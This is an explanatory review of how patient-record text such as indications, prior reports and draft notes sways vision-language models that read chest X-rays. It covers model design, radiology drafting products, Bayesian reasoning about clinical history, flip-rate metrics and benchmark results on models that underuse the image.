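# How patient-record text sways vision-language models in clinical decisions

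## What these models read and what they are used for

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. If a user supplies a chest X-ray and asks whether there is fluid around the lungs, the model can reply with a sentence, a choice from a list or a full radiology report. In a hospital, the image usually comes with a record, meaning all the text supplied with it: the reason for the scan, doctors' notes, earlier reports, the patient's age and sex, and the technical data attached to the file.

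A VLM that receives both an image and record text can change its answer when only the text changes. This is often appropriate, because a fever and a cough make pneumonia more likely. It is a mistake when, for example, the model reports fluid that an old report describes but doctors have since drained. In *MC-CXR*, a set of test cases built from chest X-rays, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) call the harmful changes "context-induced disruption". They stress that clinical context is desirable in itself and that the problem is its uneven reliability. The practical task is therefore to determine when a model should follow the record.

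### From pixels to an answer

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. A VLM treats a picture in nearly the same way. It first cuts the image into a grid of small squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, yields 14 × 14 = 196 squares. An image encoder, which is a neural network trained on pictures, converts each square into a list of numbers that also carries some information about the rest of the image. A connecting layer then reshapes these lists into image tokens that fit the language model, which processes them in the same way as text tokens. A chest radiograph often measures more than 2,000 pixels on a side, so developers either shrink it, which can blur away a hairline fracture, or cut it into tiles, which produces many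 more tokens.

The language model receives everything as one long row. Write v₁, …, vₙ for the image tokens and t₁, …, tₘ for the tokens of the record and the question. For the k-th token of its answer, y_k, the model computes

P(y_k | v₁, …, vₙ, t₁, …, tₘ, y₁, …, y_{k−1}),

a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the whole row and the part of the answer it has already written. It picks a likely token, adds it to the row and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Image and text mix through an operation called attention. At each layer of the network, every token takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that add up to 1 and that depend on the content. Nothing in this arithmetic marks the X-ray as stronger evidence than the note beside it. If the model ranks one above the other, it learned to do so in training.

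*Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four families of VLMs, including this design, in which an image encoder is attached to an existing language model. Contrastive models, such as the widely used CLIP, learn to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. A third family learns by filling in hidden parts of an image or caption, and a fourth generates images and text directly. The families overlap, and many chat-style VLMs use an image encoder from a contrastive model. Developers prefer to start from an existing language model because few research teams could afford to train one, and because it already contains medical knowledge from its training text. They then fine-tune the combined system on instructions paired with good answers, and often on ratings by people or other models.

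Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines. A commercial API model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an online service. The strongest commercial models are called frontier models. Lee and colleagues tested both kinds. Their open-weight models include the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B and the medical MedGemma-1.5-4B, which are small enough for a hospital to run inside its own network. Their commercial models are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference affects privacy, since an API request sends patient data to an outside company. It also affects research, because a scientist who has the parameters can trace how individual image tokens contributed to an answer, whereas an API returns little more than the answer. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues point out that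 a team building on someone else's model also risks unannounced changes or the model's withdrawal, a risk that open models reduce.

### How the record reaches the model

Record text arrives by several routes, and a single request may use most of them.

- The reason for the scan, which radiologists call the indication, is usually a line or two that the referring doctor types when ordering it, such as "fever and cough, rule out pneumonia".
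- Prior reports describe earlier scans. They let a reader judge whether something has grown or healed, but they describe the body as it was then.
- Draft notes contain a first opinion on the current scan, from a trainee, a colleague or another program.
- Demographics are mostly age and sex.
- Metadata travel with the image file: the date, the type of scanner, the position of the patient. Some entries are provenance fields, which give the origin of an image or the way someone processed it.
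- Retrieval-augmented generation means automatically fetching documents and adding them to the model's input. The software may search the patient's own file, hospital guidelines or the medical literature, and in many set-ups no clinician looks at the selection before the model receives it.

Lee and colleagues test models with indications, prior reports and preliminary notes, and with two kinds of visual context, an earlier X-ray and an arrow drawn on the current one. The language model receives all the text as one sequence of tokens, so unless the prompt labels its parts, a sentence that a consultant wrote this morning looks much like one that a search program pulled from the wrong file.

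### Uses at the end of 2026

The language models that clinicians already use at scale inside patient records mostly handle text alone. Yuksel (2025) describes one such assistant at a European university hospital, built into Epic, a widely used electronic record system. It runs the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own computers and retrieves patient data, clinical documents and literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with it, and 64% of them used it daily. Summaries, information searches and note drafting made up more than 70% of this use. After the hospital opened the assistant to all staff, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months. Such an assistant never examines an X-ray, but it may well summarise an X-ray report, and that summary can later become part of the record that an image-reading model receives.

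Models that read the image itself are at an earlier stage. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that VLM applications were not yet in wide use in healthcare, and drew many of their examples from related technologies. The use closest to the market is drafting radiology reports. The model writes a report from the scan, and a radiologist edits and signs it.

Harrison.ai, a radiology company, builds software of this kind. In late November 2026 it announced, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted its drafting software a status meant to speed the review of promising devices. The status does not allow the company to sell the software. The software takes in the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's clinical history and the reports of earlier studies, so nearly every kind of text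 on the list above can influence the draft. The company reports that in a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports 49% faster (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In an internal test on 14 urgent or otherwise actionable findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The 63% figure needs a count of false alarms beside it, because a program that listed every possible abnormality on every scan would score 100% on the same measure.

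Harrison.ai's underlying models are available for research. The company released Harrison.Rad 1.5 in June and Harrison.Rad 2 in November. According to *Harrison.ai releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026), the June model drafts reports from images, earlier studies and clinical context. Axis Imaging News reports that outside developers can request API access to that model.

Aidoc, a competitor, has evaluated its own drafting tool, First Read, on a larger scale. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* reports that the tool also holds a breakthrough designation for chest X-rays, though it is still investigational. In a preliminary study that Aidoc announced, independent specialists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which ones radiologists had written with the tool's help. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines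 Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that they found discrepancies of likely clinical importance in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. Aidoc presents these differences as relative reductions of 45% and 31%, but the absolute reductions are 2 and 1.5 reports per 100. The study compared radiologists working with and without drafts, so it did not measure the error rate of the drafts themselves. Blinding the reviewers removes one source of bias, but the result also depends on whether the two sets of cases were equally hard.

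Other products assemble reports from parts. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, takes findings from whichever AI models a practice has chosen and writes them into the radiologist's usual template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). DeepHealth's Reporting Pro combines dictation, AI findings, measurements and AI-written conclusions, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026). With tools like these, a false finding from one model can become input text for another program. Rad AI, another supplier, projects that its reporting products will reach 20% of US radiology, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026).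 That projection covers reporting software as a whole, so it is not a count of scans that a VLM interprets.

### Why radiologists want the history

Developers give these models the record because radiologists read it too, and it often makes them more accurate. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, most of which had the same radiologists read the same images twice with different amounts of clinical information. Most of the studies that measured accuracy found an improvement. In one, seven readers looked for subtle fractures and dislocations in 50 injured limbs. They were right 72% of the time when they knew only which part was injured, such as the hand, and 80% of the time when they knew exactly where it hurt. The request also affects what radiologists write about. In a study of neck MRI scans, readers described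 the vertebral arteries every time the request included a question about them, and never otherwise.

The benefit of clinical history varies a great deal. *Radiology reporting* cites a 1997 test in which five experienced radiologists improved only from 77% to 80% on plain X-rays. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a small study of cancer imaging, found that two experienced readers gained less than a trainee did. The benefit also depends on how clearly the image shows the problem. In one study reviewed by Castillo and colleagues, radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT when the request mentioned a suspected stroke and 38% when it did not. On MRI, which shows early strokes far more clearly, they detected about 95% either way.

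History can also mislead people. In a 1981 experiment in the same review, radiologists read chest X-rays with either an unrelated history or one that hinted at the abnormality. The hint raised their detection rate from 38% to 84%, but they also made nine false-positive calls, all for findings the history had suggested. In another study, radiologists read equivocal chest X-rays of children, some normal and some with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. They reported significantly more signs of disease on the normal X-rays when the history suggested the infection, and their overall performance fell slightly. Castillo and colleagues gave the studies they reviewed a median quality score of 4 out of 9, and only three reported both how many abnormalities readers caught and how many healthy images they correctly cleared. A later review by Yapp and co-authors, summarised in Health Imaging's *What impact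 do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, came to a similar tally. Of 22 studies, 15 showed better performance with a history, six no significant change and one a decline.

### Two kinds of question

Yapp and co-authors explain the benefit through probability. The history sets the pretest probability, the chance that the patient has the disease before anyone looks at the scan, and the image then updates it. The tool for the update is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

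odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the finding in a patient with the disease, divided by the probability of seeing it in a patient without it. If a finding appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without, its likelihood ratio is 4. When the history puts the probability of disease at 10%, the odds before the scan are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. When the history puts it at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The right answer therefore differs greatly between the two cases, even though the image is the same. If the finding is absent, the likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25, which lowers the probability.

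| Probability from the history | After the scan, finding present | After the scan, finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

The answer to "Does this patient have the disease?" should depend on the history, and a model that ignored the record when answering it would be a worse diagnostician. But "Is this finding visible on this image?" should be answered from the image alone, because a new line in the notes does not change what the image shows. Confusing the two questions can distort the estimated probability of disease. Suppose the history suggests an even chance of disease and the scan does not show the finding. The correct probability is 20%. If the history leads the reader to report the finding anyway, the calculation gives 80%, because it counts the history twice, once as the prior and once as image evidence.

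The rule for visibility questions should allow exceptions. Knowing where a patient has pain tells a reader where to look, and without that hint the reader may miss a faint line on a bone. One study in the review by Castillo and colleagues separated this effect from a willingness to call more things abnormal. Nine readers examined 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens, and their accuracy score was 0.745 when they got the history before viewing the image, 0.693 when they got it afterwards and 0.675 without any. Most of the benefit appeared only when the history could guide the search. An ambiguous shadow is another exception, since a careful reader may reasonably use the history to interpret it. But if the finding is clearly present or clearly absent, the record should not change the answer.

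### The X-rays and labels behind most of the tests

Most studies of how record text affects VLMs use MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and their radiology reports from a hospital in Boston. Because it includes successive examinations of the same patients, researchers can attach a real earlier report or swap in an altered one. They usually take the correct answers from CheXpert labels, which a program assigns based on the report text. The program labels each chest X-ray finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned.

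The labels therefore come from what a radiologist wrote, and only indirectly from the image. The radiologist normally had the patient's history at hand, so the record has already had some influence on the answers treated as correct. The set also mixes the two kinds of question. A radiologist can point to pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the film, but doctors diagnose pneumonia, which is also on the list, from symptoms and tests as well as from a shadow in the lung. A model that changes its answer on pneumonia after reading about a fever may be reasoning correctly, even though a test marks the change as an error.

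The extraction also introduces errors. For their test set, Lee and colleagues had a radiologist check the label against the image in 240 cases, and the radiologist overrode the label in 26 (10.8%). They had already excluded cases with uncertain labels or several findings, so the unfiltered collection may well be noisier. A test that uses the raw labels will count some correct answers as wrong and some wrong answers as correct.

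### How a record goes wrong

Electronic records make it easy to copy yesterday's note into today's, so a sentence about fluid in the left lung can stay in the record long after the fluid has gone. Text can also belong to another patient, for instance when staff open the wrong chart while ordering a scan, or when a search program confuses two patients with similar names. A prior report may have been accurate when it was written but describe a pneumonia that antibiotics have since cured. Lee and colleagues also list summaries that distort their source and preliminary drafts that nobody has corrected. Most such errors look plausible because they use the right vocabulary and concern the right organ, and a reader often cannot detect them from the text alone. A suspicious radiologist can open the full chart or telephone the ward, but a model answering from a single prompt can only compare the text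 with the image.

In one study in the review by Castillo and colleagues, four readers compared the original requests for 315 spine MRI and abdominal CT scans with the notes in the patients' files. In 135 cases, or 43%, an incomplete or inaccurate request could have affected the interpretation. This figure combines missing and wrong information and concerns possible effects, so it is not a rate of false statements. In a smaller study in the review, radiologists first reported CT scans knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then again with the request. The request was incorrect in five cases, and in three of those the second report was less accurate than the first.

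## How reliance on the record is measured

Developers usually describe a model's quality by its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly on a fixed test set. Accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a model will repeat an error from the record, because a correct answer can come from the image, the text or a guess. To tell these apart, researchers change one input at a time and compare the answers.

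### Why accuracy is not enough

A model can answer many questions about an image without seeing it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, and gave the same questions to MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model that received no images. The text-only model scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five VLMs. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions from a collection in which the finding was always present, where a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

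Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of present findings that a model reports and the share of absent findings that it rules out. A program that always answers yes gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%. But balanced accuracy cannot show whether a model copied its answers from an accurate report, since such a model would score well on both.

Another approach is to run the whole test again without the images. *MIRAGE* (2026) defines a "mirage-score" as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The study tested four frontier models on six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. Every combination had a mirage-score above 0.5, meaning the model kept more than half of its accuracy without the images. Guessing explains some of this. On questions with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model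 that scores 45% with the images would reach a mirage-score of 0.56 by guessing without them.

Adding the record makes accuracy even harder to interpret. In an ordinary test set, the report usually agrees with the image, so a model that uses only the report gives mostly the same answers as one that uses only the X-ray. Researchers can tell the two models apart only by making the report and the image disagree.

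### The paired test and its formulas

In a paired test, a researcher runs the same case twice with exactly one input changed. If the answer changes, the altered input is the likely cause, apart from random variation in the model's output. For case i, let y_i be the correct answer, a_i the model's answer in the first run and b_i its answer in the second. If the altered input is misleading, let z_i be the wrong answer it suggests. Writing # for "the number of cases in which", and N for the number of all cases, the three main measures are:

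flip rate = #(b_i ≠ a_i) / N

harmful flip rate = #(a_i = y_i and b_i ≠ y_i) / #(a_i = y_i)

context-aligned error rate = #(a_i = y_i and b_i = z_i) / #(a_i = y_i and b_i ≠ y_i)

The flip rate counts every changed answer, good or bad, so it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, which Lee and colleagues call the switch-to-wrong rate. The context-aligned error rate is the share of those harmful flips that landed on the answer the text suggested. A high value means that the text moved the model toward that answer, whereas a low value means that it only made the model's answers less stable.

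In an invented example, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions from the image alone and gets 80 right. A researcher then adds a misleading note to each case. With the notes, the model gets 60 of those 80 questions wrong, and in 48 of the 60 it picks the answer the note suggests. By luck, it also correctly answers 5 of the 20 questions it had missed.

| | Right with the note | Wrong with the note | Total |
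|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the image alone | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong from the image alone | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 25%. The harmful flip rate is 60/80, or 75%, and the context-aligned error rate is 48/60, or 80%. The flip rate is at least 65%, from 60 harmful and 5 helpful changes, and could be as high as 80% if the model also switched between wrong answers in the 15 cases it got wrong both times. With a yes-or-no question, the context-aligned error rate would be useless because it would always be 100%, since the only wrong answer is the one the note suggests.

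If the researcher divided the 60 harmful flips by all 100 cases, the rate would be 60% instead of 75%. Published papers use both formulas, sometimes under the same name. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which compares an old model with its updated version, defines a "negative flip rate" that divides by all cases. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) uses that formula for clinical VLMs. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) prints a formula that divides by the initially correct cases, but its figures appear to be calculated by dividing by all cases. It reports that conflicting text lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro from 83% to 17%, so at least 66 of every 83 correct answers must have become wrong, a harmful flip rate of about 80%. The paper gives 66%, the result of dividing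 by all cases.

Readers can roughly check any published harmful flip rate, because it can never be smaller than the fall in accuracy divided by the initial accuracy. In the invented example, this minimum is 55/80, or 69%. The true rate is higher, at 75%, because the five lucky corrections offset some of the harmful flips in the accuracy total.

### Swapping and removing inputs

Restrepo and co-authors call their method Selective Modality Shifting. In the 2026 version, the model decides whether a chest X-ray is normal or abnormal. The researchers chose 500 normal cases and 500 with exactly one of five findings. Suppose patient A has a normal X-ray and patient B has fluid around the lung. The test then runs as follows:

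1. In the baseline, the model receives A's X-ray with A's own text.
2. In the text shift, it receives A's X-ray with B's text. The correct answer is still "normal".
3. In the image shift, it receives B's X-ray with A's text.
4. In two further runs, it receives only A's X-ray or only A's text.

The image shift is easy to misread because the researchers still score the answer against A's original label. A model that ignored every image would lose no accuracy, so a high score in this condition is a sign of dependence on the text. In both papers, the text shift reduced accuracy far more than the image shift did.

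Swapping whole documents is simple and uses text that doctors wrote. But B's text may also differ from A's in the patient's age, sex, implanted devices and many other details, so the swap cannot show which sentence changed the answer. The type of text also affects how to judge the result, because a history only makes a finding more or less likely, while a report states the answer. The 2026 paper calls its text clinical history in some places and a radiology report in others.

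An image swap needs a control as well, because a model may react to any new picture. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore swap each X-ray twice, once for another patient's X-ray with the opposite label and once for one with the same label. Their measure, the swap specificity premium, is

share of correct answers changed by the opposite-label swap − share changed by the same-label swap.

One model in the study changed 15.0% of its correct answers after the first kind of swap and 13.6% after the second. Its premium was only 1.4 percentage points, so it reacted to the new image but hardly to the finding in it. A model that always gives the same answer has a premium of zero.

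In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) swap the X-ray for another, nearly always from the same patient, which keeps body shape and other personal features roughly constant. They record how often the swap changes the model's answer with the report and without it. The difference between the two rates directly estimates how much the report reduces the image's influence, and in their tests the reduction was large.

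Removing the image is a cruder test, because the result depends on how a model responds without one. In the tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, one model refused to answer any question about a finding when it got no image, while another kept 64% of its correct answers. The drop in accuracy would make the first model seem far more dependent on the image, but part of the difference comes from its refusals. Replacing the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat has a similar problem.

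More precise designs change only part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues black out the area that a radiologist marked as showing the finding, and compare the result with that of blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a test that erases the lesion itself, with blank and swapped images as controls. For the controls, the test counts separately how often a model reports the finding, calls it absent or asks for a better image.

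### Changing one document or one field

The MC-CXR test set changes the content of a document while keeping most of its wording. Each case begins with an X-ray on which a radiologist has confirmed a finding, X. The radiologist chooses a second finding, Y, that is plausible but does not appear with X in the current report, and then rewrites the indication, the earlier report and the preliminary note so that each points to Y. Details such as side, severity and timing stay the same. Each misleading document has a reliable counterpart, such as the patient's real earlier report. With the altered and unaltered images included, the 240 cases yield 2,522 test items.

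The reliable documents serve as a control, because any added text can change an answer. Lee and colleagues found that models abandoned an average of 28.8% of their correct image-only answers across the five kinds of reliable context, so the misleading content does not necessarily cause every flip under a misleading document. The control is imperfect. A real earlier report may be out of date, while the reliable preliminary note contains the answer because the radiologist wrote it from the current report.

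Including reliable documents in a test also keeps a model from scoring well by ignoring all text. Such a model would have a harmful flip rate of zero but gain nothing from a useful history. A good result therefore requires a low harmful flip rate with misleading text and higher accuracy with reliable text than without it.

In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) test models that judge whether a medical image is authentic or AI-generated. They give the models the image alone, then the image with basic metadata, and then the image with the same metadata plus a provenance field. This field names a hospital, AI preprocessing or an AI editing tool as the source. They compared the results for each version of the field with those for the basic metadata, and found that adding the field could reverse a verdict.

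They also ask the model for two verdicts in one reply, a final answer and a judgement based on the image alone. Their verdict split rate is the share of harmful flips in which the two verdicts differ. A split suggests that the metadata changed the conclusion but not the model's description of the image. When both verdicts change, the metadata may also have altered how the model read the image. However, the image-only verdict is weak evidence, because the model has already processed the metadata by the time it gives that verdict. A separate run without the metadata is a cleaner image-only baseline.

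### Sorting X-rays by what doctors already knew

All these tests alter an input. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, leave the images unchanged and ask how predictable each finding was before anyone took the X-ray. They studied image classifiers, which receive no text, so their results reveal more about the test cases than about how VLMs behave. The method is still relevant to VLMs because it shows how much of a good score may come from cases where the answer was already predictable from the patient's history.

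The researchers linked MIMIC-CXR to the hospital records of the same patients and collected the discharge summaries from earlier admissions, excluding everything written during the current one. Language models converted the summaries into lists of numbers, and a separate classifier for each finding used these numbers to estimate the pretest probability that the next X-ray would show it.

The main performance measure was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With old summaries alone, the AUROC was about 0.77 for lung lesions and 0.75 for fluid in the lungs, but only 0.59 for pneumonia. This difference is plausible, since cancer and heart failure last for years while pneumonia is often temporary. A simpler classifier based on word counts relied on sensible clues,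 such as "rib" and "clavicle" for fractures.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the X-rays by this probability and compared the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. The image classifiers generally did worse in the highest quarter. In the version based on word counts, the researchers set the threshold for each finding so that the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of all X-rays without that finding. For an enlarged heart, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.7% of such X-rays in the lowest quarter and 14.3% in the highest. For pleural effusion, the figures were 1.8% and 13.6%. The researchers also split the X-rays more simply, by whether old summaries mentioned the condition at all. AUROC was lower after a mention for all 13 findings, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

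Next, the researchers removed the advantage that history gives, in two ways. In the matched test, they paired each X-ray that showed a finding with one that did not, choosing patients whose histories gave nearly the same probability. Knowing the history then no longer helps to tell the two apart. In the reweighted test, they kept all the X-rays but gave each one the weight

w = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | C = c),

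where Y is the label and C is the probability from the history. The numerator is how common the label is overall, and the denominator is how likely the history made it. If 20% of patients have a finding, a patient who has it after a history that suggested 50% gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A patient who has it after a history that suggested only 5% gets a weight of 4. Surprising cases count for more, until history and label are statistically independent.

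| Finding | AUROC, all X-rays | Reweighted | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.811 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Lung lesion | 0.756 | 0.720 | 0.598 |
| Pneumonia | 0.707 | 0.692 | 0.624 |

The AUROC fell for all 13 findings in the matched test, for which there are two possible explanations. The classifiers may infer the patient's history from the image, for example from a chest drain that shows doctors are already treating a collapsed lung. Or the matched cases may be harder to read, because the X-rays of very ill patients without a given finding resemble those of patients who have it. Reweighting also breaks the link between history and label, but it keeps the easy, low-risk patients whom matching mostly discards. The AUROC fell less after reweighting, which supports the second explanation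 for much of the fall in the matched test. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot rule out either cause. Their data also come from one hospital and only from patients with an earlier admission.

A test set in which history and finding usually agree will make a VLM that follows the history look better than it is. Researchers could use the same probabilities to select real cases in which history and finding disagree, without inventing any text.

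### Where the tests can mislead

Testing a model against labels taken from radiology reports is circular when the model also receives the report, because high accuracy may show only that it can find the answer in the text. The flip rate avoids this problem because it does not use the labels, but it cannot show whether a change improved the answer. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with labels that people had assigned by hand, and the effect of the report persisted. However, those people had labelled the reports, so this check does not provide an independent reading of the images.

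Guessing can inflate the harmful flip rate, because a model that guessed correctly once may guess wrong on the next run. MC-CXR offers 12 options, so random guessing is right 8.3% of the time, and the ten models in that study scored between 8.3% and 35.8% from the image alone. A model that guessed afresh in each run would have a harmful flip rate of 11/12, or 92%, even if the text had no influence on it. Guessing affects the context-aligned error rate less, because random errors would match the suggested answer only about one time in 11. Lee and colleagues found that 74.6% of harmful flips under misleading text matched the suggested answer, which guessing cannot explain.

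Models can also change their answers when the input stays the same. When Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 a second time on 73 cases with the same instruction, 5 answers (about 7%) changed for the misleading earlier reports and 8 (about 11%) for the misleading notes. The model name they used does not fix the exact version, so the developer may have updated the model between runs. Running each unchanged input twice would give a baseline for this noise, but most studies report a single run.

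The way researchers extract the model's answer also affects the measured flip rate. In one experiment without reports, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues obtained a flip rate of 10.3% by comparing the model's probabilities for the lowercase words "yes" and "no". The rate was 17.4% when they included other forms of the two words, such as capitalised ones, and 11.6% when they used the model's written answers. When they told the model to answer Yes or No, all three methods gave about 18%.

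The harmful flip rate uses only the initially correct cases, which can leave very few. In MC-CXR, this subset ranges from 20 cases for the weakest model to 86 for the strongest. If 15 of 20 correct answers become wrong, the rate is 75%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. If 60 of 80 become wrong, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 65% to 83%. Each model also has its own subset, so a comparison between two models is partly a comparison between different X-rays. In Chiu and colleagues' study, labelling AI-generated images as coming from a hospital barely changed the average detection rate, yet the average harmful flip rates ranged from 46% to 75% across the three datasets. The models had initially detected so few of these images that a handful of changes produced a large percentage.

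Forced-choice tests don't let a model flag a conflict between the image and the record, which would often be the best response. A radiologist who sees a clear lung and a note about a large effusion may ask whether the note belongs to the right patient. In MC-CXR, the model must choose one of 12 letters, and any other reply counts as wrong. The test therefore treats a model that would have flagged the conflict like one that never detected it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues offered an "Uncertain" option in one of their checks and still found that the report reduced the image's influence. Forced choice is therefore unlikely to explain their result, but it could still affect results in other tests.

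Artificial text may be more misleading than the errors in real records, or misleading in a different way. A second radiologist reviewed 51 of the MC-CXR cases and confirmed the correct finding in 43, but judged the misleading finding clearly plausible in only 31. Restrepo and colleagues used GPT-5 to write five supposedly irrelevant old reports, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. They made these reports normal when the current chest X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal when it was normal. One of the five was a chest X-ray report that contradicted the current image. A model that changed its answer may therefore have responded to the contradiction or to the overall tone, and the test cannot distinguish these effects from distraction by irrelevant text.

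Even with realistic text, a harmful flip rate measures what happens after an error has entered the record, not how often errors enter it. If 2% of records contained a misleading note and a model with 80% accuracy had a harmful flip rate of 75%, the notes would turn 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 1.2% of all answers from right to wrong, or 12 in every 1,000 cases. None of these studies measures the share of records that contain misleading notes.

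Finally, a model may have seen the test cases during training. MIMIC-CXR is public, and Lee and colleagues state that they cannot check whether the models they tested were trained on it. A model that remembers the original report could answer correctly without interpreting the X-ray, and it might also resist a rewritten report. Chiu and colleagues added 200 cases from a private collection of children's chest X-rays to reduce this risk, but other researchers cannot repeat the test on private data.

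## How far the image shapes the answer, and why text displaces it

A VLM can underuse the image even when no one has inserted an error in the text. Researchers have measured this both for models that receive only an X-ray and a question and for models that also receive the radiology report.

### Answers from an X-ray and a question

Lotfinia and colleagues audited eight open-weight systems: five VLMs, two language models that received only the question, and a classifier that received only the image. The classifier is a simple statistical model built on RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays. The researchers swapped each X-ray for another patient's and counted how many initially correct answers changed. No system received a full report or a patient history with the X-ray, although some questions quoted one sentence from a report.

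| System | Changed, new X-ray has the opposite label | Changed, new X-ray has the same label | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 66.0% |
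| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 0% | 0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 0% | 0% | 43.3% |

A model that read images perfectly would change every answer when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, and no answers when the new image had the same label. Gemma, MedGemma-1.5 and Qwen changed about half their answers after opposite-label swaps and about a quarter after same-label swaps, so they use the image, but not reliably. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model made for medical images, said yes every time it gave an answer. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital.

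Much of MedGemma-27B-text's 55.3% score on the full question set came from answering yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. It still scored higher than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). On the questions that need the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's, while MedGemma-1.5's was only 4.6 points higher. Image use also varied by finding. When the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, the classifier and the three VLMs that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of these four systems changed less than 6%.

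Blacking out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. Blacking out an area of the same size in a comparable position elsewhere changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%, so for Qwen the marked area mattered little more than the other one. The models' rates with the marked area hidden were comparable to those of radiologists. When two radiologists read 100 of the same X-rays with that area hidden, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other 13.3%. The three VLMs fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. Enough evidence often remains outside the masked area that an unchanged answer may still come from the image.

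The radiologists were much more accurate than the eight systems. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%, but the radiologists saw the X-rays at more than twice the resolution in each direction. The VLMs' stated probabilities did not show which answers depended on the image. All three VLMs that used the image were slightly less confident in correct answers that changed when the marked area was hidden than in correct answers that stayed the same.

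### Benchmark scores without images

The same problem appears in frontier models. According to *MIRAGE*, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept on average 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without the images. The medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable to being answered without images.

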